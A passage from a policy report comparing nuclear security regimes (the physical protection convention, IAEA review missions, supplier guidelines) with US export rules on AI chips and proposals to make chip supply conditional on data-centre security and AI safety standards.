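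A general safety condition would also have added to an old grievance. Article IV of the NPT recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and developing countries regularly argue that supply conditions infringe it (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses*, 2025). Suppliers can defend safeguards by citing the treaty's rules against weapons. The NPT has no rules on reactor accidents, so suppliers would have had to defend a safety condition on other grounds.

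## The physical protection treaty and IAEA review missions

Physical protection has its own treaty, the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. Governments adopted it in 1979, a year after the suppliers published their guidelines, and it took effect in 1987. At first it mainly covered shipments between countries. In 2005 the parties agreed to extend it to nuclear material and facilities within each country. The IAEA also sends teams of experts to countries that ask for a review of their nuclear security.

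### Rules for shipments

Annex I of *The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* sets protection levels for material in international transport. These levels closely match the minimum measures in the suppliers' Annex C, for both transport and storage along the way. Annex I also covers natural uranium, which is outside all three categories. For shipments of more than 500 kg, it requires advance notice of the means of transport and expected arrival time, and confirmation of receipt.

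Under Article 4, a party may not export nuclear material or authorise its export until it has received assurances that the material will have this protection during the journey. This requirement is stricter than paragraph 3 of the suppliers' guidelines and binding in international law. But it covers much less, because the journey ends when the material reaches the receiver's facility. An exporter of 10 kg of plutonium needs an assurance that escorts will accompany the plutonium to the gate, but Article 4 does not require the exporter to ask about the vault where it will be stored.

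Article 4 also affects countries outside the treaty. A party may not import nuclear material from a non-party without the same assurances. It also may not let material travel between two non-parties through its territory, ports or airports unless it has received assurances "as far as practicable". A non-party that wants to sell to a party, or ship through one, therefore has a reason to meet the Annex I levels, much as a buyer has a reason to meet the suppliers' conditions.

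The article does not specify who has to give the assurances or what evidence should support them. The exporting and importing countries can agree that the importer will obtain the assurances. American officials told GAO that the convention gives no country a right to verify another's physical protection.

### From shipments to domestic sites

The original convention did little to protect material that stayed in one country. Each party had to make theft of nuclear material a crime, extradite or prosecute suspects, and help other countries recover stolen material. These duties covered material at home as well as in international transit, but the required protection levels covered only material in international transit. A party therefore did not have to secure plutonium in a domestic laboratory, although it had to make stealing it a crime.

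By 1999 a number of countries thought the treaty was too narrow, according to EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2006)518* (2006), in which the European Commission proposed that Euratom accept the later Amendment. These countries were concerned about material in domestic use, storage and transport, and about attacks on nuclear facilities. In June 2001, three months before the September 11 attacks, the head of the IAEA set up a group of legal and technical experts to consider a revision. A conference in Vienna adopted the Amendment on 8 July 2005.

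Under the new Article 2A, each party must maintain a physical protection regime for the civil nuclear material and facilities under its jurisdiction. The regime should protect material against theft, help the country find any that goes missing, protect material and facilities against sabotage, and limit the harm from radiation if sabotage succeeds. Each party also needs laws on physical protection and an authority to apply them.

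Article 2A also contains twelve "fundamental principles". Under Principle K, for example, operators and authorities should prepare and practise emergency plans for responding to theft and sabotage.

The new duties are loose, however. Parties apply the principles only "insofar as is reasonable and practicable", and Article 2 leaves responsibility for physical protection "entirely" with each state. The Amendment did not extend Annex I to domestic sites, so the treaty sets specific minimum measures for a shipment of plutonium but only general duties and principles for the laboratory that receives it. Article 4 still covers only transport, so a party may export fuel to a country with a badly guarded reactor as long as it has assurances about protection during the journey. The treaty also excludes military material, which accounts for most of the world's HEU.

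Euratom is a party to the physical protection treaty alongside its member states because of a 1978 ruling by the European Court of Justice. The court held that Euratom's task of preventing diversion under the Euratom Treaty covers all diversions that entail a security risk, and that "safeguards" in that treaty therefore include physical protection. The ruling supports the view that guarding material is a way to prevent diversion. But it depended on the wording of the Euratom Treaty, and the IAEA had taken the view that its own safeguards do not include physical protection.

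The Amendment took effect on 8 May 2016, according to OECD NEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*. This took almost eleven years from its adoption because two-thirds of the parties first had to ratify it. The convention had 118 countries and Euratom as parties in 2006, so about 80 ratifications would have been enough then. But if later parties count towards the total, as the wording suggests, every country that joined the old convention without accepting the Amendment raised the number of ratifications needed.

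According to the IAEA, the convention had 165 parties in July 2025, and 138 of them had also joined the Amendment. The other 27 had no treaty duties to protect material at home beyond those in the original convention.

### How an IPPAS mission works

The treaty does not provide for inspections. Each party informs the IAEA of the laws that put the treaty into effect, and the parties meet to review how it is working. The first conference under the Amendment took place in 2022, and the second is due in April 2027. Unlike the Convention on Nuclear Safety, the treaty does not require parties to submit regular reports for others to question, and Article 6 allows a party to withhold information if disclosing it would endanger the party's security.

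A country that wants an outside opinion can invite an International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) mission, which the IAEA has offered since 1995. IAEA's *Strengthening Global Nuclear Security Through IPPAS Missions* (2025) describes the service as voluntary and confidential. The host chooses what the team will review from five modules:

- national regulation
- nuclear facilities
- transport
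- the security of other radioactive material, such as sources in hospitals
- computer security

The IAEA is developing a sixth module, on accounting for and controlling nuclear material. These measures are useful against theft by employees, who may be able to remove small amounts without setting off an alarm.

After the request, the IAEA assembles a team of specialists from several countries. Pakistan hosted its first mission from 28 September to 9 October 2026, and Daily Excelsior's *Pakistan has 'robust' nuclear security regime* lists the team's seven members. The former head of Morocco's nuclear safety and security agency led the team, which also included experts from China, Romania, Russia and Slovakia and two IAEA staff members. They reviewed Pakistan's laws and regulations and met officials from the regulator and the atomic energy commission. They also visited one site, the KANUPP power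 station in Karachi, which closed in 2021 and still stores spent fuel.

An IPPAS team compares the country's physical protection with the IAEA's recommendations, including INFCIRC/225. This takes some judgement, because countries organise their security differently. A senior IAEA official told GAO that these differences are acceptable as long as the parts together form an effective regime. The team then gives the host recommendations and suggestions, and notes any good practices that other countries could copy.

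The public usually learns very little of what these missions find. The IAEA announced that Pakistan's regime was "robust" and "appropriately implemented at the facility visited". It also said that the team had recommended improvements, but did not describe them. Readers can easily take such a statement as a broader endorsement than it is. Rediff's headline, *IAEA clean chit for Pakistan's nuclear weapons* (2026), was wrong, because the team had visited a closed civilian power station.

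A host can request a follow-up mission to check whether it has carried out the advice. With the host's permission, the IAEA also adds good practices to a database that it set up in 2016. The database holds more than 500 entries, but only each country's designated contacts can use it. Other governments can therefore learn from what a host does well, but the database is not meant to show where the host's security is weak.

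By December 2010 the IAEA had completed 49 review missions in about 30 countries. It completed the 100th in Zambia in 2023, and the mission to Pakistan was the 112th. The pace has risen from a little over three missions a year to about four. More than 60 countries have now hosted a mission, most of them only once or twice.

The number of missions is a poor guide to how much bomb material the experts have seen. One team visited a cancer hospital in Zambia, and another visited a Rwandan thermal power station that uses radioactive sources. The missions have also been concentrated in Europe. The IAEA reports that 60 of the first 100 were there, 18 in Asia and the Pacific, 11 in Africa, nine in Latin America and the Caribbean, and two in North America.

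### Whether the missions improve security

The IAEA says recommendations from IPPAS missions have led to "tangible improvements" around the world, but it gives no figures. Follow-up missions provide better evidence, because outside experts can compare what they see with an earlier team's findings. In Switzerland, a later team found "significant progress" on the findings of a 2018 mission, according to the European Nuclear Society's *Successfully Concluded Three IAEA Missions to Europe*.

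Only 22 of the first 100 missions were follow-ups, however, so at most 22 of the other 78 could have had one by then. Some of the 78 were probably too recent for a follow-up. The follow-ups may also give too favourable a picture, because a government that has acted on the advice has more reason to invite a team back than one that has ignored it. Even where security improved, the government might have planned the improvements before the mission.

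No independent study seems to have examined whether missions improve security across countries. Researchers would need the confidential reports to do one. GAO could count passes and failures among American visits because its auditors had access to the teams' records. Nobody seems to have published a similar count for IPPAS.

There are good reasons for confidentiality. A detailed report could show a thief which alarm to avoid, and a government that expected bad publicity might not invite a team at all. But these reasons do not explain why outsiders know so little about the results, because a host could publish how many recommendations it has received and how many it has carried out without describing any of them.

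### The nuclear security summits

Four summits between 2010 and 2016 encouraged governments to ratify the Amendment and accept reviews. President Obama hosted the first in Washington in 2010, and the others were held in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016. Natha (2012), in *Nuclear Security*, describes the 2010 meeting as the first international gathering to focus on preventing nuclear terrorism, and the Seoul meeting as partly a progress report on the Washington one. Leaders who made public promises knew they would meet again two years later.

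At The Hague, 35 countries also pledged to meet the aims of the IAEA's recommendations and to host peer reviews from time to time. This made hosting reviews a political commitment for those countries, though not a legal one.

The Amendment took effect five weeks after the last summit, and Pakistan was among the countries that ratified it that year. The summits probably sped up ratification because leaders wanted something to announce at them, though it is hard to tell how many countries would have ratified by then anyway. The summits also had limited reach, since only about 50 countries took part and Russia stayed away from the last one. No later series of leaders' meetings has replaced them.

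### Supply conditions and the treaty compared

| | Supply condition | Convention with the Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | A recipient that has made an agreement with a supplier | Every party that has joined the Amendment |
| What the duty covers | Supplied goods and, in American agreements, certain material made with them | Civil nuclear material and facilities under the party's jurisdiction |
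| Level of protection | A level that the supplier and recipient agree on | Annex I for international transport, general duties and principles at home |
| Outside checks | Visits, if the recipient allows them | IPPAS missions, if the country requests them |
| Response to poor protection | The supplier can delay or refuse the next shipment | Negotiation over a dispute, then arbitration or the International Court of Justice unless a party has opted out |

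The treaty's main advantage is that it covers material that supply conditions do not. A country that mines and enriches its own uranium may need nothing from a supplier, but if it joins the Amendment it has to protect that uranium. The treaty also applies to civil material in the five nuclear-weapon states, while the suppliers' guidelines cover only exports to countries outside those five. Pakistan is outside the NPT and does not have full-scope safeguards, so most suppliers cannot sell it reactors or fuel and have little to bargain with. It has still accepted the Amendment and hosted an IAEA review mission.

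The treaty also avoids the complaint that suppliers dictate terms to their customers, because importing countries could vote on the Amendment and it binds only those that join. But a government that does not want the duties can stay out, and a party can leave the convention with 180 days' notice.

The treaty is much weaker when a country fails to protect its material. A party could in principle take a neighbour to court over a badly guarded reactor, but it would have to show that the neighbour had failed to do what was "reasonable and practicable" without any right to enter the site. A supplier can delay a shipment without proving a breach, though this only puts pressure on a country that still wants fuel.

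The two routes can support each other. American law allows the United States to suspend nuclear cooperation with countries that have not ratified the convention. A supplier could also ask a recipient to host an IPPAS mission before a shipment and to share the report. This would give the supplier an independent assessment, and the recipient might accept an IAEA team more readily than a foreign government's inspectors. The suppliers' guidelines do not include such a request. Making one could also make the missions less useful, because a host that might lose its fuel over a bad report would have a reason to hide problems from the team.

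## Security conditions on exports of AI chips

Data centres that hold AI chips have no equivalent of INFCIRC/225 or of the IAEA's review missions. A condition on how buyers secure the chips therefore has to come from the exporting country. In practice that is mostly the United States, whose export rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology or equipment.

An intruder at a data centre could steal the chips or the model weights stored there. Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. A customer in another country could also rent the chips remotely under a false name. American rules have addressed all three dangers since January 2025, but those now in force deal mainly with remote use.

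### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports of advanced chips, published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. The rule would have required exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with some exceptions. According to Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025), BIS would have weighed the sensitivity of the destination, the amount of computing power and "the security requirements agreed to by the recipient". Security has also been a factor in licensing American nuclear exports since 1978.

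Companies could avoid separate licences by becoming "validated end users", buyers that BIS had approved in advance. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes two kinds. Universal validated end users could build data centres in most of the world, but had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries. National ones could build only at specified locations and up to a specified size. Both had to meet security conditions and report to BIS.

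The rule was looser for companies from 18 trusted countries. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the certificate that these buyers had to sign before receiving chips under the main exception. To prevent diversion, they promised not to resell the chips, or rent them out for certain kinds of training, without permission. They did not have to promise to guard the chips. But a company that used the same exception to receive the weights of the most advanced closed models had to store them in a facility that met three paragraphs of BIS's security guidelines. It was reasonable to put the security of the weights first, because a thief can make any number of further copies of stolen weights but not of a stolen chip.

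Validated end users had until 15 January 2026 to meet their security requirements. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. These requirements were the most detailed security terms the United States had written for chip buyers. There is therefore no record of whether data centres could meet them or how BIS would have checked.

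### Terms for China and the United Arab Emirates

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its policy on licences to sell Nvidia's H200, and chips of similar or lower performance, to China and Macau. It previously presumed that it would refuse these licences, but now considers them case by case if the exporter provides certain certifications. The summary at the start of BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) includes the condition that "the recipient has demonstrated sufficient security procedures". The regulation itself is weaker. The exporter "must describe the physical security" of the recipient, but the regulation sets no standard for it. An exporter could therefore meet this requirement by accurately describing weak security, though BIS could then refuse the licence.

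The terms on remote access are more specific. The recipient must explain how it checks its customers, and the exporter must list any intended remote users in China, Russia and six other places. A recipient that rents out computing power needs BIS's agreement to pass model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence. Like the American terms on plutonium made from American fuel, this rule extends the supplier's conditions to what the recipient makes with the goods.

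BIS plans to "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate", but this does not give its officials a right to enter a Chinese data centre. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from every shipment before it leaves, but it tests the chips' performance, not the buyer's security.

Under the US rule, the main concern about recipients is that the chips will serve the Chinese military or intelligence services. Physical security is an odd remedy for this, because guards at a data centre, like those at a reactor, are unlikely to stop their own government.

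The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is closer to the nuclear case, because the United States trusts it but worries about who might get the chips from it. The two governments agreed on a framework for AI cooperation in May 2025. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a BIS rule that took effect on 10 July 2026, lets UAE government agencies and approved companies receive advanced chips without a licence. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) lists the first approved companies as G42 and Core42 from the UAE and eight American firms, including Microsoft and OpenAI.

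When another company applies for approval, BIS considers American security and foreign policy interests, including the company's "compliance capabilities and track record". This could include how well the company guards its data centres, but BIS's explanation of the rule sets no level of protection. The rule makes security equipment easier to obtain by letting the approved American firms bring thermal imaging cameras to their UAE data centres without a licence, but BIS does not mention a duty to install them. BIS also has an export control officer in the UAE, who works with local authorities to keep smugglers from diverting American goods.

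G42 and Core42 will have to apply for approval if they have not become American companies by 6 April 2027. BIS could then ask about their security, much as a nuclear supplier can when a fuel licence comes up for renewal.

### The draft global rules and the rule of November 2026

In March 2026 the press reported that the Commerce Department was drafting licensing rules for chip exports to all countries, including allies. According to All About Industries, even installations of fewer than 1,000 chips might need approval. To qualify for an exemption, the exporter would have to monitor how the buyer used them, and the buyer would have to accept technical measures that prevented it from linking the chips into larger clusters. Bigger projects would need clearance before the exporter could apply for a licence, and might have to accept on-site inspections by American officials. For the largest projects,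 the US government could require security guarantees from the recipient's government and investment in the United States, with the Saudi and UAE agreements as a model.

This draft was closer to the nuclear rule than anything BIS has adopted. Larger sites would have faced stricter requirements, and a government would have had to take responsibility for the largest ones. The inspections would have gone beyond paragraph 3, which gives suppliers no access. But officials said the drafts could still change a great deal.

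In November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a narrower rule. The rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives its effective date as 19 November.

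An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide a large amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, another country under an American arms embargo, or Macau. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts this at about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips.

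BIS also expects exporters to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. American companies in those five countries are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports on the buyers, chips and quantities.

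The November rule is mainly a diversion condition, because it controls who may use the chips. It also affects conduct, since a data centre has to keep checking its customers for as long as it operates. But the National Law Review's summary of the rule includes no standard for protecting buildings or networks, so a data centre that screened every customer carefully could still comply even if a hacker stole its model weights.

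The rule also formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, along with its data-centre programme for validated end users. The National Law Review lists no change to the January terms for China, so the description of physical security still appears to be required in December 2026. This is the only explicit site-security requirement in the three BIS rules of 2026. Individual licences may contain stricter terms, but they are usually confidential. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS has not explained what it will consider when reviewing data-centre applications under the November rule.

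### Paragraph 3 rewritten for a data centre

Here is paragraph 3 adapted to AI chips, with brackets where the nuclear rule relies on something that may not exist for data centres:

> (a) Data centres that hold [listed items] should have effective security against unauthorised use, theft and copying, at levels consistent with [an outside standard]. (b) [The responsible party] should carry out the security measures. The supplier and recipient should set the levels, which depend on [a scale of sites], in an agreement. (c) The parties should define in each case who is responsible for security during shipment [and among the companies that share the site].

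The table shows how far American rules could fill the brackets as of December 2026. It also covers checks and failures, which paragraph 3 of the nuclear guidelines omits.

| Point | Nuclear supply | AI chips in December 2026 | Can it be filled today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items covered | Material and facilities on the trigger list | Advanced chips and servers on the US control list | Yes for chips, mostly no for model weights |
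| Graded levels | Three categories with minimum measures | Thresholds for licences, none for site security | No |
| Outside standard | INFCIRC/225 | None | No |
| Who implements | The recipient's government | In practice, the companies at the site | Partly |
| Who checks | Nobody by right; American teams visit by permission | BIS, by whatever methods it chooses | Partly |
| Response to failure | Consultation and possible suspension of supply | Refusal of a licence or approval | Partly |

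The control list already covers the chips. The Diffusion Rule added the weights of the most advanced closed models, but BIS removed that control in November. The China terms still restrict some transfers of weights.

An outside standard would be harder to find. Auditors certify companies against ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, but each company chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers and which risks it will accept. Two certified data centres can therefore have very different security. INFCIRC/225 has a similar weakness, because each state decides what threat its sites must withstand. BIS could also start with its own guidelines from the Diffusion Rule. The nuclear suppliers began with their own protection levels, so a chip exporter need not wait for an international text.

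The scale for ranking sites would need more thought. BIS could base it on computing power, which it already measures, and require more guards and alarms at a site with 16,000 chips than at one with 750. This would work for preventing theft or misuse of the chips, but not theft of model weights. A company may train a model on tens of thousands of chips, then store a copy at a small site. If the model has 500 billion parameters of one byte each, the copy takes up 500 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single server with eight H200 chips. A scale based on computing power would put this server in the lowest class, although its contents might be worth more to a thief than all the chips at a much larger site.

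A data centre would therefore need one scale for its computing power and another for the weights it holds, and the stricter result would apply. The IAEA's Revision 5 does something similar by grading theft and sabotage separately. The drafters would still have to decide which models need the strictest protection, and models have no equivalent of the 5 kg threshold of U-235 for Category I.

Paragraph 3 makes the recipient's government responsible for security. At a data centre, one company may own the building while others guard it, own the computers, protect the networks and rent the computing power. The landlord's guards can do little if a tenant's employee exposes a password to hackers. The agreement would need to name one company responsible for security across the whole site, even if others do the work. The government would still have to handle some tasks, such as sending armed police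 or investigating a spy.

If a buyer's security fails, BIS can refuse a licence or withdraw an approval. But no published term defines what counts as inadequate security, so a buyer could not tell in advance which lapse would stop its next delivery.

### How chips differ from nuclear material

**Numbers and ownership.** Only seven countries held Category I amounts of American HEU in 2015, whereas advanced chips are spread across many private data centres, more than any government could guard or inspect. But an exporter could set a threshold that exempts small sites, as Annex C exempts small amounts of most materials. Large numbers of chips are also hard to steal. Nvidia's own eight-chip H100 server weighs roughly 130 kg, so 750 chips would fill about 94 servers weighing about 12 tonnes in total, while the 16 kg of HEU that an unskilled bomb-maker might need would fit in a bag. Stealing 750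 chips would probably require inside help, and an owner could more easily resell them quietly. Guards do little to stop a dishonest owner, so periodic chip counts may be more useful than more physical security.

Regular inventories can reveal a theft of plutonium but not of model weights, because a hacker who copies the weights leaves the originals in place. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, the 500 gigabytes in the example would take less than seven minutes to copy. An operator can still use the combination of detection, delay and response that protects a vault. If it limits the server's outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, the same copy takes almost six days, which gives its staff time to notice. This only works if the thief cannot get around the limit, and a busy commercial service may need faster connections.

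**Remote use.** A customer abroad can rent an AI chip without anyone exporting it, whereas nobody can use a fuel rod remotely. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The November rule closes much of this gap for large customers from restricted countries, if it survives. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests that the agency doubted it already had that authority.

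Spies can try to steal model weights over the internet from anywhere, and an official touring a data centre cannot see software flaws. An update can also introduce a new flaw, so a good inspection result may be out of date within weeks. But specialists can test a network remotely, and far more often than American teams visited foreign reactors. Physical protection would still matter, because an intruder or a bribed technician with access to the machines can bypass many of the digital defences.

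A chip exporter has less reason than a nuclear supplier to fear losing sales to a competitor with weaker terms, because buyers of the most advanced AI chips have fewer suppliers to choose from. Nvidia and AMD are American companies, and the November rule kept the provision that applies American controls to certain chips made abroad. Chinese chips are an alternative, but BIS warned in May 2025 that using them, including Huawei's Ascend series, "risks violating" American export rules. Strict security terms could still push some buyers towards Chinese chips.

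Buyers also want each new generation of chips, which gives the exporter repeated chances to ask about security. This leverage is weaker than with reactor fuel, because a power reactor without fresh fuel has to shut down within a year or two, while a data centre without new chips keeps running and gradually falls behind. The leverage works best on companies that want to expand.

A supplier can expect many buyers of AI chips to pay for basic security even if the export conditions don't require it. The owner of a valuable model does not want a competitor to steal it, and a cloud company that lost a customer's weights would lose other customers too. But a company has reason to spend only as much as a theft would cost it. If a hostile government could use the stolen model to attack other countries, most of the harm would fall on people who are neither shareholders nor customers. A condition would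 be needed mainly to make companies pay for the extra security that protects these people.

### Whether companies would allow access

Sovereignty and reciprocity, two of the main obstacles to a right of access in the nuclear case, matter less when the buyer is a private company. A company has no sovereignty, and a data-centre company in Malaysia that admitted American inspectors would have little basis for asking to inspect Microsoft's buildings in return. Many cloud companies already admit auditors because their customers expect it. A commercial buyer would probably accept a right of access in its purchase contract if it could not get the chips otherwise.

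The November rule offers some support for this. An exporter has to ask the data centre's operator about its checks on customers. If the operator cannot or will not answer adequately, the exporter is presumed to know that the chips are for a restricted use and needs a licence, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the refusal as a warning sign that the exporter has to resolve. Either way, refusing to answer makes it harder for the buyer to get the chips. A government that turned away an American nuclear team faced no such automatic consequence. BIS could write a similar rule for security, requiring a licence for further chip exports to any data centre that refused an inspection. The November rule is too new to show how companies will respond, and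 answering questions about customers is easier than letting inspectors see the network.

The buyer's consent to inspections may not be enough. American officials would also need the host government's permission to conduct them on its territory, and China in particular might refuse. The buyer's tenants may also object, because inspectors could see their confidential work.

Private auditors might meet less resistance. The laboratories that test chips for China must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the sale, and BIS can disqualify them at any time. BIS could approve security auditors on similar terms and let buyers pay them. Buyers would then tend to choose lenient auditors, so BIS would need to repeat some audits.

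State buyers would be the least likely to give inspectors access. The UAE's government agencies, including its armed forces, are likely to object for the same reasons as the governments that hold American nuclear material. BIS approved all of these agencies in July 2026 without requiring an application, so it gave up its best opportunity to ask for access, unless the two governments agreed on it privately.

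## Proposals to make AI safety a condition of chip supply

A data centre that is secure against intruders can still run an AI system that harms people elsewhere. Several researchers, executives and politicians have therefore proposed making chip supply depend on how recipients develop and use AI. Nuclear suppliers have attached very few safety conditions to supply, beyond asking buyers of enrichment and reprocessing technology to commit to IAEA safety standards.

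### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed an agreement led by the United States and its democratic allies and open to most states that accept its terms. The essay appeared in Lawfare and on the Institute for Law & AI's website. Its title refers to President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech.

Members would commit to regulating frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, within their borders and to sharing its benefits, especially with poorer countries. They would also commit to coordinating export controls on chips and cloud computing, so that non-members could not undercut the first two commitments.

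The best argument for the package is that one country would struggle to sustain careful regulation alone. Companies and talented staff can move to a country with looser rules, and a catastrophe caused there could harm everyone. The United States and its allies could discourage this because they contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. Benefit-sharing would compensate countries for the cost of regulation, and O'Keefe wants the recipient countries to help design the package from the start. The recipients of nuclear goods had no such role when the suppliers met in London.

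An international organisation would publish the safety standards, and each member would write them into its own law. Regulators would monitor the largest users of computing power to find the developers of frontier models. Those models would undergo tests for dangerous capabilities before release, and the agreement would not cover a model that had none. The organisation's experts and other members would check whether each government was enforcing the rules, and one that was not could be expelled and lose access to chips.

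O'Keefe acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether members could verify compliance at an acceptable cost, that a government may be lenient with its own military projects or its leading company, and that a country could accept shared chips and then leave the agreement. Nuclear suppliers have that last problem too, because after delivery they can withhold only what the recipient still needs.

The essay draws loosely on the NPT and the IAEA, but it models the AI standards on the IAEA's safety standards, which are mostly not a condition of nuclear supply.

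### Other ways to attach the condition

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" whose members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to a country until an International AI Agency had certified that country's regulation of frontier AI. The regulation could eventually include risk assessments before large training runs, audits of data centres and a regulator with the power to block a model's release. A country that failed certification could improve its rules and try again.

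Belfield's strongest argument is that chip suppliers have more leverage than nuclear suppliers. He cites a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use product that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a country can't rely on a stockpile for long. He concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling and that importers such as the United Arab Emirates might resent it. China might also resent it, though he points out that certification would offer it a way to regain access to chips it cannot now buy.

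Belfield models the agreement on Article III of the NPT. This precedent is weaker than it looks, because IAEA inspectors check accounts of nuclear material, while the proposed agency would have to judge how well a government regulates its companies. Belfield also expects inspections to take time to set up, since the IAEA took about thirteen years from its founding to settle its model inspection agreement.

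Other proposals would build the condition into the chip. In the "safety-conditioned export framework" of Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, manufacturers would gain wider access to foreign markets by adding tamper-resistant modules to their chips. He suggests starting with three rules:

- The chips keep a signed record of every training run above a set amount of computing.
- The most capable models run only on approved machines, which makes secret copying harder.
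- The chips report at regular intervals that they comply, and lose some capability if they miss a report.

Officials could check these rules without entering the building, and regional bodies such as the African Union could do some of the checking. Gomes argues that export bans without such an alternative push users towards smuggled chips and unsupervised providers. He notes that in December 2025 the US Department of Justice broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. But most chips already in use would lack the modules, and a model that meets all three rules can still be dangerous.

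Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* would put the burden on American manufacturers. A company in certain less trusted countries could import the equivalent of 200 Nvidia H100 chips a year without a licence, or 1,700 if the chips had approved security features. These features could verify a chip's location or make the chip much less useful for training dangerous models. The exporter would not need to judge the recipient's laws. Burga would not rely on these features in China or Russia, because a determined government might defeat them. The proposal would have amended an exception in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS has since rescinded.

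A bill in the US Congress goes further. It would ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without safeguards for AI safety, workers and the environment, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Bernie Sanders's Senate office. It would also halt new data centres in the United States until Congress passes similar safeguards, so other countries could not object that Americans were exempt. But a country with excellent AI regulation and weak labour law would still get no chips. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data center construction* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber.

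In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join if they were willing to meet the coalition's standards, and each would keep authority over its own affairs. Domestically, he wants outside experts to test frontier models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. Members would also have to reject AI-powered repression, so the conditions would go well beyond safety.

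Amodei's plan could draw in countries that might resist a direct demand, because membership could become more valuable as the coalition grew. His company stands to gain if foreign competitors cannot buy chips. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* criticises the plan as "Cold War logic in AI clothing".

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes the structure closest to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A multilateral body would set the terms for chip exports in line with global safety standards, and national agencies would grant or refuse the licences.

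### Objections to the nuclear comparison

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons to reject the comparison. AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. It has no input that suppliers can withhold as effectively as enriched uranium or plutonium, because smugglers can move chips and developers can learn to use fewer. Its military value rises gradually with performance, whereas even one crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position.

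The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) adds that AI has no equivalent of the line between civil and military nuclear programmes. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade, and an inspector can tell the difference, but the same AI model might help a chemist develop either a drug or a poison.

These objections are strongest against a ban on spreading AI. A safety condition applies to authorised civilian work too, so it doesn't require separating peaceful from military uses. It still depends on the supplier's leverage. If a developer can get enough computing power from smuggled or Chinese chips, its government has less reason to accept the supplier's terms.

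AI Frontiers prefers standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). But aviation also makes access to a market conditional on safety. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether other countries' regulators meet ICAO standards, and airlines from a country that fails cannot start new services to the United States. This may be a better precedent for an AI safety condition than anything in nuclear supply, though international aviation standards already existed when these assessments began.

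Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because we can learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. She also warns that a club of advanced countries could deepen global inequality, a complaint others have long made about nuclear supply.

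### Finding a standard and grading it

A safety clause modelled on paragraph 3 would call for "effective" safety in the development and use of listed AI systems, at levels consistent with an outside standard. That standard could be the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. It could also be a developer's own safety framework or ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation.

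| Candidate | What it covers | How it grades danger | Weakness as a supply condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, safety chapter | Risk assessment, testing, security and incident reports for the most capable models | Each developer defines risk tiers | Two developers can draw the lines differently |
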